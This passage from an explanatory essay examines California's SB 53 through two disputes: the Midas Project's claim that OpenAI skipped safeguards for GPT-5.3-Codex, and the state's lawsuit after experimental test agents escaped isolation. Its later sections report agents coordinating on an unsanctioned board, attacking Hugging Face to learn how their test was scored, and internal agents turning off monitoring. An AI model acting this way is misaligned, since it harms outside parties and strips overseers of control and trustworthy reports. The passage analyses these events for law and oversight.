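An audit's result also depends on which document the auditor works from. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, complained that Anthropic's compliance framework for SB 53 is weaker than its Responsible Scaling Policy and has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Dario Amodei defended having both documents as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. An auditor working from the weaker document could give Anthropic a clean report even if the company had broken a stricter promise in the other.

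Companies can also change the thresholds. The August risk report records changes to Anthropic's definitions for automated research and new biological weapons. Mowshowitz thinks the biological weapons definition now focuses too narrowly on whether a model can replace scarce human experts. He expects any leading company whose model crosses a threshold in an apparently harmless way to rewrite the threshold or find another way around it. An auditor would not object as long as the company announced and justified the change.

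A compliance audit is still worth having because many failures in 2026 were cases of a company not doing what it said it was doing, such as keeping test agents off the internet. An auditor could catch those failures without estimating risk.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the act took effect and concerned the wording of OpenAI's framework. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that the framework required special safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

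Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI denied breaking the law. The company said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report that accompanied the model.

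The Midas Project objected to the timing of OpenAI's clarification, arguing that a company should resolve an ambiguity in its rules before releasing a model. Calvin thought the original wording was not ambiguous. If a developer could retroactively clarify its framework in each new system card, the duty to follow the framework would have little force.

OpenAI and the Midas Project also disagreed about whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, and admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global rankings for completing tasks independently. The earlier model's lead makes a confident finding that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy harder to defend, but it doesn't prove that the model had it, since a model can be better than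 its rivals and still fall short of OpenAI's definition.

If the case went to court, OpenAI might not be able to rely on SB 53's defence for reasonable, good-faith statements, because that defence applies only to the ban on false statements. The law has no matching exception for a developer that breaks its framework through a sincere misreading. OpenAI would need to persuade a judge that its reading was correct, or at least that an unclear promise should not expose it to a penalty.

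The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets". The dispute also illustrates the incentive to keep frameworks vague, since the Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI had written down a specific requirement.

### The attack on Hugging Face

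In a much more serious case, in July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of unreleased experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Agents running on those models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

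On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that the company deliberately leaves out safeguards when training and testing models, missed signs that agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

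The complaint's caption lists two California laws that predate SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law lets officials act against something that harms or endangers a considerable number of people, such as a factory that pollutes a town's air. Neither the caption nor the complaint's introduction mentions SB 53.

SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly. A practice is "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaks another law, and the complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. If those policies included its SB 53 framework, which must cover internal use, that failure would also violate SB 53.

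The state has good reasons to lead with the older laws. The attack killed nobody, and no public information suggests it caused $1 billion of damage. SB 53 treats a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The agents' conduct might count as deception that undermined OpenAI's controls, but the state would have to show that this conduct revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A nuisance claim does not depend on the number of casualties. The older laws also offer stronger remedies. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. SB 53's enforcement provisions offer only fines. The Unfair Competition Law caps civil penalties at $2,500 per violation, but a court can count a great many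 violations.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify agents that depart from instructions. The complaint about being singled out is partly right, since Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems during tests. However, Anthropic found four incidents, and none involved hundreds of agents acting together. The complaint is also a weak defence against a claim that the problem was foreseeable, because OpenAI could foresee a problem that the whole industry had identified.

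Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If the state is right, Bonta has struggled, even with subpoena power, to get the kind of evidence that embedded evaluators now receive by agreement.

The lawsuit also shows that a company can be sued over what it says about risk even if it avoids numbers. In the opening pages, the state uses OpenAI's assurances of robust monitoring and secure test environments as evidence of deception. It uses the company's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, made over nearly a decade, as evidence that OpenAI could see the danger coming. None of the statements it describes there is a probability.

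OpenAI did not have to write a release-day report on these models, because the harm happened before any release. The SB 53 duties that best fit the case are the framework's provisions on internal use and the confidential summaries of internal risk for the state. Those summaries would be useful only if the company knew what its agents were doing. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off.
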